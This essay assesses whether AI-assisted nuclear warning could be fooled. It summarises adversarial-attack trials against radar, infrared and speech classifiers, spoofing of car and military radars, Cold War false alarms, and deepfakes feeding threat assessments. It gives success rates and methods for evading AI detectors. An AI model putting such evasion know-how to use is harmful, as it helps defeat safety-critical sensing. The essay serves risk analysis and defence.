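The radar trial was a simulation. Zhang and colleagues at RAND trained a model to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in SAR images, then added the computed reflection of a corner reflector. This cheap metal object sends a radar's signal straight back and appears as a bright spot. The researchers measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how accurately a model both locates and names objects.

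The model scored 57 percent on ordinary images. With a reflector on each vehicle, the score dropped to 32 percent. It stayed at 57 percent when reflectors were scattered at random, so the effect depended on their placement. The team then retrained the model on images that included reflectors on vehicles, and the score recovered to 56 percent.

Retraining helps only a defender who already knows the trick. But a bright reflector also attracts attention and might prompt someone to send a camera for a closer look. An attacker with a suitable transmitter could do better by inserting false information into the radar image, which would mislead both analysts and software. Zhang and colleagues at RAND saw no reason why anyone able to do that would settle for fooling only the AI. They concluded that AI target recognition adds no practical weakness to SAR, leaving aside attacks on the digital data.

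Their last trials concerned intercepted speech, which matters to strategic warning because an analyst may need to know whether a general or a junior officer gave an order. They used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers to test a program that matches a voice to a list of known speakers.

| What the team did to the recordings | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% |
| Lowered the volume | 75% |
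| Added a calculated disturbance too faint to notice | 70% |
| Added ordinary static | 56% |
| Lowered the sampling rate, which discards some of the sound | 32% |

Two of the three crude methods beat the sophisticated attack, the calculated disturbance. A small reduction in the sampling rate, one of the crude methods, seriously degraded the classifier's performance but was inaudible to people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sophisticated attack, because its designers built it to fool transcription software and the RAND team tested it on a program with a different task. It was extremely effective against transcription software. A recording of "we plan on retreating" was transcribed as "continue forward", although it sounded unchanged to a listener.

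That result came from altering the audio file. When the team sent recordings over a radio link, both the altered and unaltered ones picked up so much noise that the transcription software could not work properly. A newer method had succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of tests that played the sound through the air, but researchers typically run such tests in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Zhang and colleagues at RAND thought attacks on speech were approaching practical use and were more worried about them than about the visual and radar attacks.

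### What RAND concluded, and what it left out

In December 2022 Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. An attacker needs a lot of information to design them and often has no practical way to deliver them. Older tricks may be cheaper and work better. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original researchers had picked their best examples.

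The trials support that conclusion for the cases they covered, but not for nuclear warning as a whole, because every trial was about hiding something. The team left decoys and other causes of false positives for later work, and discussed them mainly as a way to waste analysts' time until the defender gave up on the software. In nuclear warning, an attacker's whole aim could be to get a single false positive believed.

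Their reassurance also depends partly on defenders being able to recover. Once a defender notices an attack, engineers can train the model on examples of it, so each attack may work only once. The team expected countermeasures to take days or weeks to develop, which may be tolerable in a long conventional war. But a leader deciding whether to launch on warning has minutes, and one success might be enough for an attacker who wanted to cause a false alarm.

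Finally, the team assumed that the attacker could act only through the physical world. To alter data inside the network, an attacker would first have to break into it, and the team did not assess how hard that would be.

### Infrared trials in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have extended these attacks to infrared, the type of radiation that warning satellites detect. Most of them hide people from detection software that uses thermal cameras. These cameras record heat rather than colour, so printed patterns don't work. Researchers instead cover parts of the body with cold packs or heat-blocking material, and the shape of the cold area causes the software to miss the person. The camera still measures the scene correctly, and someone looking at the image would presumably recognise a human being with dark blotches.

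Two of these trials were physical and took place at close range. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a single pattern of cold patches to work on any wearer. At distances of 4.8 to 8.4 metres, it hid the wearer in 92.59 percent of the images in which the detector would otherwise have found a person. The success rate was 100 percent up to 6 metres and fell to 85 percent at the longest distance, where blur reduced the contrast.

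The background made a bigger difference in *AdvDyn*, by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at China's National University of Defense Technology. Their patches of foil and tape succeeded 94 percent of the time indoors, 82 percent in front of vegetation and 53 percent in a city. Patterns designed for one setting did badly in others. The countryside version succeeded 91 percent of the time among vegetation but only 31 percent in the city. The team then built a panel that can switch between patterns electrically. When it showed the matching pattern, it succeeded 82 percent of the time in the countryside and 56 percent in the city. In digital tests on several detectors, the success rate ranged from 86 percent down to 24 percent and was lowest against one of the newer designs. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use therefore can't count on the highest rate.

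Reported success rates also depend on how researchers define success. They usually count an attack as successful if the detector's confidence score, between 0 and 1, falls below some threshold. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, object that a high threshold makes weak attacks look strong. One earlier method succeeded about 95 percent of the time with the threshold at 0.8, but only 10 percent of the time at 0.6. In most of the successes counted at 0.8, the detector had still noticed the person but was less confident.

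Yong and colleagues then tested their own heat-blocking shape on a person who walked towards a thermal camera. The table gives the success rate at three alarm thresholds.

| Distance from the camera | Alarm above 0.5 | Alarm above 0.3 | Alarm above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 metres | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 25–35 metres | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15–25 metres | 31% | 16% | 4% |

Their attack also mostly failed when the detector was sensitive enough. A warning system could likewise gain some protection against hidden objects by lowering its threshold, but it would then produce more false positives, and an attacker could more easily cause one deliberately.

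Distance also had different effects in these trials. Hu and colleagues' patches became less effective as the person moved away, while Yong and colleagues' shape worked best at the far end of its range, because more of the body was visible to the detector up close. There seems to be no general rule about the effect of distance within a few tens of metres. We can infer little from these trials about attacks on a satellite, which may be 36,000 kilometres from the missile it is observing.

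### False obstacles from a real heat source

*The Heat is On* (2026) comes closer to the question RAND left open, because its physical tests made false objects appear as well as hiding real ones. It covers thermal cameras for self-driving vehicles, which adjust the picture before passing it on, for example by stretching the contrast to make small temperature differences visible. A strong heat source in view can upset these adjustments, and other objects may then fade from the picture or a false warm shape may appear.

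In driving tests at up to 40 kilometres per hour, the researchers created false obstacles 91 percent of the time and made the system miss pedestrians up to 100 percent of the time. The false obstacles persisted for minutes after the attack ended. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, a survey of attacks involving heat, Aaryan and Zhou (2026) note that such an obstacle could trigger emergency braking.

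This attack causes an error inside the camera, before the classifier receives anything, so a person watching the camera's output would also see a misleading picture. *The Heat is On* assumes that the attacker controls the heat source and knows how the camera processes its images, which would be hard to learn about a secret satellite. But an attacker may not be necessary, because naturally present heat sources can set off the same faults, according to the University of Florida (2026), where one of the researchers teaches.

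Warning satellites must also correct their measurements and separate a plume from a warm, changing background. There is no public information on whether any of them has a comparable flaw. But developers who test only the classifier would miss such a flaw, because the classifier may process the false data correctly.

At least one recent infrared attack exists only as computed images. *AirflowAttack* (2026) generates a pattern resembling hot-air turbulence and adds it to infrared images of the Earth's surface to mislead models that interpret such images in words. Similar software might search satellite imagery for strategic warning. Producing the same pattern in real air over a real site would be much harder.

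### Recent work on radar

Attacks on SAR recognition are still studied in simulation. Lemeire and colleagues took real radar images of military vehicles, collected in the 1990s, and calculated how reflectors around a vehicle would change them. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction, but Lemeire and colleagues searched for arrangements that would work from many directions. Four simulated reflectors fooled the model 69.1 percent of the time when the attacker knew everything about the model. They state that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system, but this covers only published work, and a government that had tried one might well keep it secret.

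The physical evidence for false radar targets is stronger, though it comes mostly from attacks on small commercial radars. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) surveys attacks on car radars. One method inserted false objects into commercial automotive radars in moving conditions at a range of more than 100 metres. Another worked in a controlled laboratory, but nobody has verified it on the road. The survey also covers MadRadar, a system that can work out an unfamiliar radar's settings and then make objects appear, disappear or shift position.

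These attacks fool the sensor, so they would also fool a person at the display. But attacks on a car radar are weak evidence about missile warning radars, which are large fixed installations with far more power and, presumably, defences against military jamming. Design also affects how vulnerable military radars are. Those that find a target's direction from a single pulse are less vulnerable to jammers that manipulate a signal over several pulses, according to *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*.

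A tracking program makes deception harder because it links successive detections into a path. *SpoofTrackBench* (2025) tests this by adding three types of false detection to recorded radar data on airborne targets: ghosts with no object behind them, readings that drift slowly away from the true path, and mirror images of real objects. A ghost that appears once is easy to discard, but drifting readings are more troublesome because they start from the true path and each small error looks plausible. The false readings were inserted directly into the data, so the study tests a tracker's resistance to them but not how an attacker would introduce them.

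### What carries over to missile warning

None of these trials involved a warning satellite, a missile warning radar or a program trained to recognise missiles. Some of the physics still applies to such systems, and most of it makes it harder for an attacker outside the network to simulate a launch.

A false launch must look like a hot plume that is bright enough to detect from orbit and that brightens, moves and lasts as a rising missile's would. Printed or cold patterns like those in the RAND and thermal-camera trials offer no obvious way to do this. From orbit, a plume covers very few pixels, which leaves little room for a detailed pattern, and a heat source on the ground does not move as a missile would.

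Radars must then pick up an object on a consistent ballistic track. After its engines stop, a missile follows a path determined by gravity and, once it returns to the atmosphere, by drag. Each radar measurement therefore limits what the next can be. The track must also lead back to the place and time of the supposed launch. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review, warns that a method that fools a detector in individual images may be weak once a system follows objects over time. A missile's path is far more predictable than a pedestrian's, so a false track should be easier to detect.

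The most obvious object with both a hot plume and a ballistic track is another rocket. The sensors would detect a real object, and the error would be in judging what it was or where it was going. A third party trying to start a war between two other countries would find this hard to arrange, because it would have to launch from a place that implicated one of them.

Hiding a real missile from the infrared satellites also looks hard. Nobody can put a cold patch over a rocket's exhaust, and suppressing a single reading wouldn't be enough because the satellite takes another moments later. An attacker might have more success later in the flight, when the engines are off and defenders must distinguish warheads from decoys. But the launch has probably set off an alarm by then, so confusion at this stage would affect the count of warheads more than the judgment of whether an attack had begun.

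The drone and SAR results apply more directly to strategic warning, where software searches images for launchers, bombers and activity at bases. RAND objected to enormous patches mainly because nobody could carry them on a vehicle, but a base doesn't move. A pattern the size of a football field is at least conceivable there, though it would be very conspicuous. Plain camouflage or a dummy launcher would probably be cheaper, and would fool people as well as software.

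### The network route

An intruder who reached the data itself could avoid nearly all of these physical obstacles. Zhang and colleagues at RAND set this case aside partly because someone with that much access could do more destructive things than alter an image. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise says that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than carefully calculated inputs for attackers who already have access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

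An intruder's choice of method would probably depend on the aim. To cause a false alarm, the intruder has to convince people as well as software, so a subtle adversarial example would help little. Clearly visible false missile tracks would work better, like those a training tape put on NORAD's screens in 1979. To conceal an attack, a subtle change has an advantage because everything would still look normal. RAND's digital result, with detection close to zero, is more relevant to concealment than its drone flights, because height and print quality don't limit an intruder who alters the data directly.

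The public doesn't know how hard it would be to break into a nuclear warning network. Such networks presumably have dedicated links, unusual equipment and staff who watch for intruders. The companies that build the sensors and write the software may be easier targets, and an intruder at one of them could perhaps alter the software before it reached the military.

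## Does cross-checking between sensors catch false data?

Three accidental Cold War false alarms give some idea of what happens when false data enters a warning system. In two of them, the error arose inside the computer network, which an intruder would also want to target, and the screens showed an attack that no sensor had detected. The people on duty rejected all three alarms within minutes, but evidence from other sensors was decisive in only two cases.

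### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, gives the number of missiles as 1,400 in one place, but its 2012 publication *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* quotes an account in which the White House heard of 2,200.

In this incident, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live warning display. People usually say that someone loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. After four months of investigation, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that nobody could reproduce the failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

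The false data therefore entered after the sensors and before the screens. The system then automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, as designed. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes the picture on the screens as a realistic attack on the American command system and nuclear forces, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false.

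Officers at four command posts could check NORAD's reports against some sensor data that they received directly. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by two senators who investigated the system (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains that the infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which watched for missiles launched from submarines, sent their data straight to these posts. NORAD also analysed the data and sent the posts its results.

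Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the comparison to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within sixty seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. A conference of senior officers judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, it took eight minutes for NORAD to state that it was confident no attack was under way, which may be a later point in the same process.

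By then at least ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's emergency command aircraft, which left without him. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for tests, but the money was not available until after the incident. The Air Force then set up an off-site test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors. Before that facility opened, test data was mistaken for real data twice more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on 5 March a radar site's computer processed a simulated target as real, and that on 6 March a switch in the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia let test data through. Officers caught both errors immediately. But a general was supervising each test, and before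 the second one the organisers had notified every user 72 hours in advance, which a deceiver would not do.

### June 1980: zeros that became twos

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and soon it showed 200. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, records that six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by the early warning radars, and that six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, then 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

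The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's test messages. NORAD constantly sent these messages to the other command posts to check that its communication lines worked. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's own display received its information by another route, so it showed no false missiles.

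According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts were convinced within minutes that the data was wrong because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The conference did not close until 32 minutes after the first false display, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

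The same fault had appeared for six seconds on 28 May, and it came back on 6 June. After 3 June, engineers had installed a program to detect and stop the error if it recurred, but the program did not detect it in time, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown wrote to Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computer system. He later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

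A competent intruder who controlled the same equipment could in principle have sent every post the same believable attack instead of random 2s, which would have eliminated two of the three clues. The only remaining evidence that the displayed attack was false would have been that the sensors had reported no attack, as was largely the case in 1979.

In response, NORAD changed the routine message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added a display of what it was sending to others. SAC's duty officers were told to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. NORAD also switched temporarily to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This was a sensible way to avoid the old fault, but in this mode every command centre received the same information, so if the backup had gone wrong, all the screens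 might have shown the same error.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked alarms from a new satellite system. The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more. An alert went automatically to general staff headquarters, according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Peace Magazine, 2000).

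This time the misleading data came from a sensor. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were in line when the alarm went off. High clouds could have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor, where it would have resembled the glow of a rocket's exhaust. They present this as their best guess, since nobody recorded the clouds.

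According to BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, radar operators told Petrov that they had registered no missiles, although the rules said that the decision had to be based on the computer's readings. Their report was weaker evidence than it seems, because the radars around the Soviet Union could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon. That gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites were supposed to give about 30. The radars would also have registered nothing during the first several minutes of a real attack from Montana.

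Petrov judged the alarm false because it showed only five missiles, and he had learned to expect a massive American strike if war began. He was also suspicious because the alarm had passed 28 or 29 levels of checking, which he doubted was possible under the circumstances. He decided in less than five minutes, but he could not be certain until some 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed and nothing had exploded.

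If those 28 or 29 checks all use the same infrared reading, one patch of reflected sunlight can pass every one of them, so they don't count as separate confirmations.

The plausibility argument was fragile too. Forden points out that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake. The simulated attack of 1979 would have passed Petrov's test, and someone fabricating an attack could choose a number of launches that fits what the victim expects.

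The following year the Soviet Union apparently began to keep an early-warning satellite over the eastern Atlantic, which viewed the same missile fields from a very different direction. Although both satellites used infrared, and so did not provide dual phenomenology, the second one dealt with the problem because clouds that reflect the sun towards one satellite will not reflect it towards the other at the same moment. A second sensor helps when its errors have different causes from the first sensor's. Using a different physical effect is a good way to achieve this, but a different viewing angle can be enough.

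### How much a second alarm is worth

In 1979 the American command posts held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America, according to Hart and Goldwater. None of the detections was an attack. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show why a second sensor matters so much when alarms are frequent and attacks are rare, and what can ruin its value.

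Suppose the chance of an attack in any given interval is 1 in a million. Each of two sensors detects 99 percent of attacks, and each gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 intervals without an attack. In 100 million intervals, about 100 contain an attack, and one sensor detects about 99 of them. It also gives about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its roughly 10,099 alarms are real.

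If the two sensors make their errors independently, a false alarm on one doesn't make a false alarm on the other more likely. In the 10,000 intervals in which the first sensor gives a false alarm, the second also gives one about once. Both sensors detect about 98 of the attacks. So 98 of 99 double alarms are real, which means that the chance of an attack is about 99 percent when both sensors give an alarm.

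Now add a shared fault, some failure that sets off both sensors' alarms together, with a chance of 1 in a million per interval. It produces another 100 false double alarms, roughly as many as there are real ones. The formula is

P(attack | both alarms) = p·d² / [p·d² + (1 − p)·(s + (1 − s)·f²)]

- p is the chance of an attack in the interval, before anyone considers the alarms.
- d is each sensor's detection rate.
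- f is each sensor's own false-alarm rate.
- s is the chance of a shared fault.

The formula leaves out the tiny chance that the shared fault occurs during a real attack. For a single sensor, it reduces to p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·f].

| Evidence (invented numbers) | Real attacks with this evidence, per 100 million intervals | False cases | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
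| Two alarms, no shared fault | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two alarms, shared fault of 1 in a million | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| Two alarms, shared fault of 1 in 100,000 | 98 | 1,001 | 9% |
| Three alarms, all exposed to the 1 in a million fault | 97 | 100 | 49% |
| One alarm, while a working second sensor detects nothing | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

When both sensors raise an alarm, a shared fault a hundred times rarer than either sensor's ordinary false alarms can cut the chance of a real attack from 99 percent to 49. Even if each sensor's own false-alarm rate fell to 1 in 100,000, that chance would still be only about 49 percent. A third alarm from a sensor exposed to the same fault wouldn't raise it, while one from a sensor the fault can't affect would raise it to about 99.99 percent. Finding and removing the shared fault would therefore achieve more than the same effort spent on improving the individual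 sensors.

The last row roughly matches the situation in 1979 and 1980. An alarm is far weaker evidence of an attack when a second sensor should have confirmed it but didn't than when there is no second sensor to check. But the row applies only if a real missile would already be detectable. In Petrov's first minutes, the radars could not yet have detected one, so the lack of radar detection should have barely changed the estimate.

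The calculation also treats false alarms as accidents that happen at a steady rate, but a deceiver would choose when to cause one. For deliberate deception, s has to include the chance that someone tries to fool both sensors and succeeds, which can't be estimated from records of past accidents.

### How two sensors can be wrong together

Two sensors that measure different things can still share a fault if their data passes through the same software or communications equipment. In June 1980, SAC's screen showed missiles from submarines and then missile detections attributed to the early warning radars. A single chip had produced both reports, but someone looking only at that screen might have thought they supported each other.

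Machine learning programs can also make the same error because they were trained on the same data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that different models often made the same mistake on the same altered image, as described earlier, so checking one image classifier with another may not catch the alteration. This finding applies less directly to an infrared program and a radar program, because their inputs are so different that an alteration designed for one would probably not work on the other. The more likely problem is that developers train both programs on the same set of simulated attacks. If the simulation wrongly treats an unusual space launch as an attack, or someone has tampered with its labels, both programs may learn the same error, and their agreement could later be mistaken for confirmation.

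A fault can also lie in the sensor fusion stage. Corrupted fusion software can turn accurate readings into a false warning of attack, even if the sensors are independent. Something close to this happened in 1979, when a display showed many missiles although the satellites and radars were working perfectly.

Officers escaped that error because they could bypass the combined picture. A system that reduced its evidence to one confidence score would make this harder, particularly if the score came from a machine-learning model that nobody could interpret. A score of 97 percent looks the same whether it rests on two separate detections or on one detection counted twice. Command posts that still receive the separate readings can tell the difference if someone has time to check them.

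Zhang and colleagues at RAND nevertheless recommend fusion as a defence. They conclude that combining different types of sensors, and data with different sampling rates and image resolutions, can further reduce the risk from adversarial examples. That seems right for the problem they studied, an enemy trying to hide something, because a vehicle painted to fool a camera still reflects radar waves. But the benefit depends on the rule for combining the reports. The enemy has to hide from every sensor if one detection is enough to raise an alarm, but may need to hide from only one if two must agree. With the invented numbers, requiring both sensors to agree raises the share of missed attacks from 1 percent to about 2 percent, even without interference.

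Finally, people can make reports from separate sensors depend on each other. Suppose a radar crew learns that the satellites have reported a launch. The crew may then look again at a faint echo that it would normally dismiss and decide that it is a missile. Looking again is reasonable, but the second report is no longer independent of the first. If news of a satellite alarm raised the crew's false alarm rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance that two alarms meant an attack would fall from 99 percent to about half. The 1 in a million shared fault has the same effect, but here all the equipment is working properly. Asking for the radar crew's assessment before telling it about the satellites would avoid this, although people might not follow that procedure in a real emergency.

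### Why a vote is not enough

The simplest way to combine sensors that disagree is by majority vote. Zhang and colleagues at RAND examined a road accident that shows this method's weakness. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had tried to deceive the car. Its radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to federal investigators, but the software's label for her kept changing between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

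A vote uses only the sensors' readings from one moment. With several possible labels, there may be no majority, or the majority may change with the next reading. Two sensors that share a fault will also outvote a third that is correct. In the Tempe crash, the object's path mattered more than its label. Its successive positions showed it moving across the road towards the car's lane, so the car needed to brake whatever the object was. If the software had kept the track history when the label changed, it could have predicted a collision before identifying the object.

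Software and officers can test a missile warning by checking the history of reports behind it. According to Hart and Goldwater, in a real attack the satellites should detect the launches first, a coastal radar should pick up the submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the northern radars should pick up the ICBMs several minutes after that. On 3 June 1980 the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles as having already landed, though it had never shown them in flight. A program that required a continuous track from launch onwards would have rejected them without having to detect the chip fault behind them.

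The 1979 simulation would have been harder to reject by checking track history, because it was designed to look like an attack developing over time. A good forger would design false data the same way. Checking track history works best against accidents and careless intruders, though it also forces a careful deceiver to fabricate a whole sequence of events.

### How hard is it to deceive two physical effects?

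Defenders of current early-warning systems have a strong argument that cross-checking makes them harder to deceive. The experiments described earlier fooled one sensor or classifier at a time, but an attacker outside the network would need to fake a missile plume and a radar track that agree with each other. This is more than twice as hard as fooling one sensor, because two deceptions that each work separately will still fail if they don't match.

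American officials have long relied on this reasoning. The phrase "dual phenomenology" does appear in an unclassified government document, the 1980 Senate report, despite what Hays says. In it, Hart and Goldwater call the two-sensor design "fundamental and critical" and describe it as a cross-check for ambiguous data.

The reply is persuasive about decoys, heat sources and radar jamming, but weaker where the sensors are measuring something real. On 3 October 1979, Colonel William Odom, a White House military adviser, joined an emergency call at 4 a.m. Odom (1979) recounts in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom wrote that it was chilling to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer considered raising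 the alarm to the highest level, but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

A real rocket can be even harder to dismiss. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket whose flight resembled that of an American submarine missile sent to blind Russia's radars. Forden argues that Russia's satellites, which were watching the American missile fields, must have shown that no massive attack was following. The cross-check worked because the satellites could show whether a larger attack was under way, though they could do little to show whether that rocket carried a warhead.

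Time also limits cross-checking, because the first reactions to an alarm come before the second type of sensor can contradict it. In June 1980, SAC started its bombers' engines within two minutes, long before northern radars could have confirmed a real ICBM attack. Hart and Goldwater defend this easily reversed precaution as prudent. But a deceiver who wanted only those early reactions, perhaps so that the other side would see bombers preparing to fly, would need to fool just one sensor for a few minutes.

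An attacker could also stop the second sensor from working instead of deceiving it. With the invented numbers, the chance of an attack after one alarm is 1 percent if the second sensor isn't working, compared with 0.01 percent if it is working and detects nothing. Jamming or disabling a radar would therefore remove the best evidence that an alarm is false. It would also look like the opening move of a war, so it would probably affect officers' judgment more than these numbers suggest.

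Cross-checking is much less effective against an intruder inside the network. Heat and radar echoes are different signals, but both reach the command post as computer data, and an intruder who can change one set may be able to change the other to match. The protection then depends on how separate the two streams stay, in equipment and software, until a person compares them. In 1979 and 1980, older and cruder parts of the system, direct lines from sensors and phone calls between officers, provided much of this separation. Modernisation that merges these paths for speed could weaken the safeguard even if every sensor improves.

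False data can also make a real attack harder to recognise. The command posts seemed confused for a while even after they had identified the data as erroneous, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the posts could have handled a real attack that followed false data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. Cross-checking would expose each false report, but every check takes up attention, and an opponent could use a series of obvious errors to hide a real attack.

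The value of a cross-check depends on what people believed beforehand. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the initial scepticism in 1979 to low tension between Washington and Moscow, although relations were already difficult. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks that officials might have been jumpier, and might have launched bombers or worse, if the false warnings had coincided with serious tension or Soviet missile tests. A crisis raises p in the formula. If intelligence had persuaded officers that the chance of an attack in the interval was 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million, a single alarm from the same imperfect sensor would imply a 91 percent chance that the attack was real, and waiting for the second sensor would be much harder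 to justify.

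## Could fabricated media distort a nuclear threat assessment?

Infrared warning satellites detect heat and warning radars detect echoes, so a forger outside the network who has only a convincing fake video cannot trigger the automatic alert that starts the American warning process.

The clip can, however, change how likely people think an attack is before any alarm sounds, which is p in the earlier formula. That estimate comes from strategic warning, which draws on imagery, intercepted speech, official statements and open sources. A forger can fabricate all of these. The table repeats the earlier calculation for different values of p, using the same two hypothetical sensors.

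| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | After one alarm, while a working second sensor detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 9% |

If a fabrication persuaded officers that an attack was a hundred times more likely than they had thought, an alarm they would have dismissed as almost certainly false would seem as likely to be real as false. A second sensor that detects nothing still lowers the estimate a great deal, but in the last row it leaves a 9 percent chance of nuclear attack, which few leaders would ignore.

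Fabricated media could also mislead officials after an alarm. According to *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), US officials trying to verify an apparent attack might check social media and foreign news for accounts from the ground, along with satellite data and foreign leaders' recent statements. A fake that appeared in the few minutes available for these checks could seem to confirm the alarm, although the forger would need lucky timing or a way to cause the alarm too.

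### From a post to a leader's briefing

Intelligence agencies don't publish their procedures in full, so the following account of how fabricated media could distort an assessment is a reconstruction. It starts with a fabricated satellite image that shows mobile missile launchers leaving their base.

A forger first publishes the fabrication, preferably somewhere that looks independent of any government. Meyer's *Fake News, Real Consequences* describes how this worked in 2016 for a false story that the United States had moved nuclear weapons from Turkey to Romania. The story appeared on Euractiv, a Brussels news site, and the Russian state agency Sputnik then repeated it in several articles. A forger can also impersonate a reputable source. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reports that during the 2026 Iran war, an X account used the stolen logos of MizarVision, a satellite-imagery company in Shanghai,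 to post fake pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar.

Software then collects the image along with a huge amount of other material. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, has described AI that combines thousands of data sources into a single overview and updates it almost every minute, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Американские военные больше не знают, чему верить* (2026). At this stage, a program may store twenty reposts of one fabrication as twenty separate items.

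Next, a model labels the image or summarizes the posts about it. If the forged image shows missile launchers, "missile launchers" is the correct label, so an attacker doesn't need the adversarial examples described earlier. The summary is more likely to contain an error. For example, "An unverified account posted an image that appears to show launchers outside their base" can easily become "launchers have left their base".

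The analyst who then writes a report probably has the best chance to catch the fake, because they can look for the original image, ask who took it and request a new picture of the same place. But an analyst who works from the summary may not know that the claim is based on one anonymous post.

Finally, officers, civil servants and political appointees decide what to tell the leader and how to present it, as Dumbacher notes. The claim may therefore reach the leader as a single sentence in a list of worrying signs. In a slow crisis, there is time to go back and check it.

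### Ukraine and Russia, 2022 and 2023

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers altered the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24 so that President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to be telling Ukrainians to give up their weapons. A deepfake video of Zelensky with a similar message appeared on Ukrainian websites. *Russian War Report* (2022), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, describes how a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel shared the video and the surrender messages spread on the Russian social network VK.

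Zelensky quickly posted a rebuttal, and Ukrainians mocked the video's poor picture and sound. Fortune (2022) describes the president's head crudely placed on a pale, motionless body. In *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) report that Ukraine's government had also warned people before the invasion that Russia might fake a surrender. They think the hack was the more worrying part, because people usually judge a clip by its source, and this one appeared on a real news organisation's website.

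Zelensky's rebuttal didn't convince everyone. DFRLab found commenters in Russia who thought he had released the video in desperation and then changed his mind. A denial from the person in a video is good evidence for people who trust that person, but in a nuclear crisis it would have to convince an enemy government.

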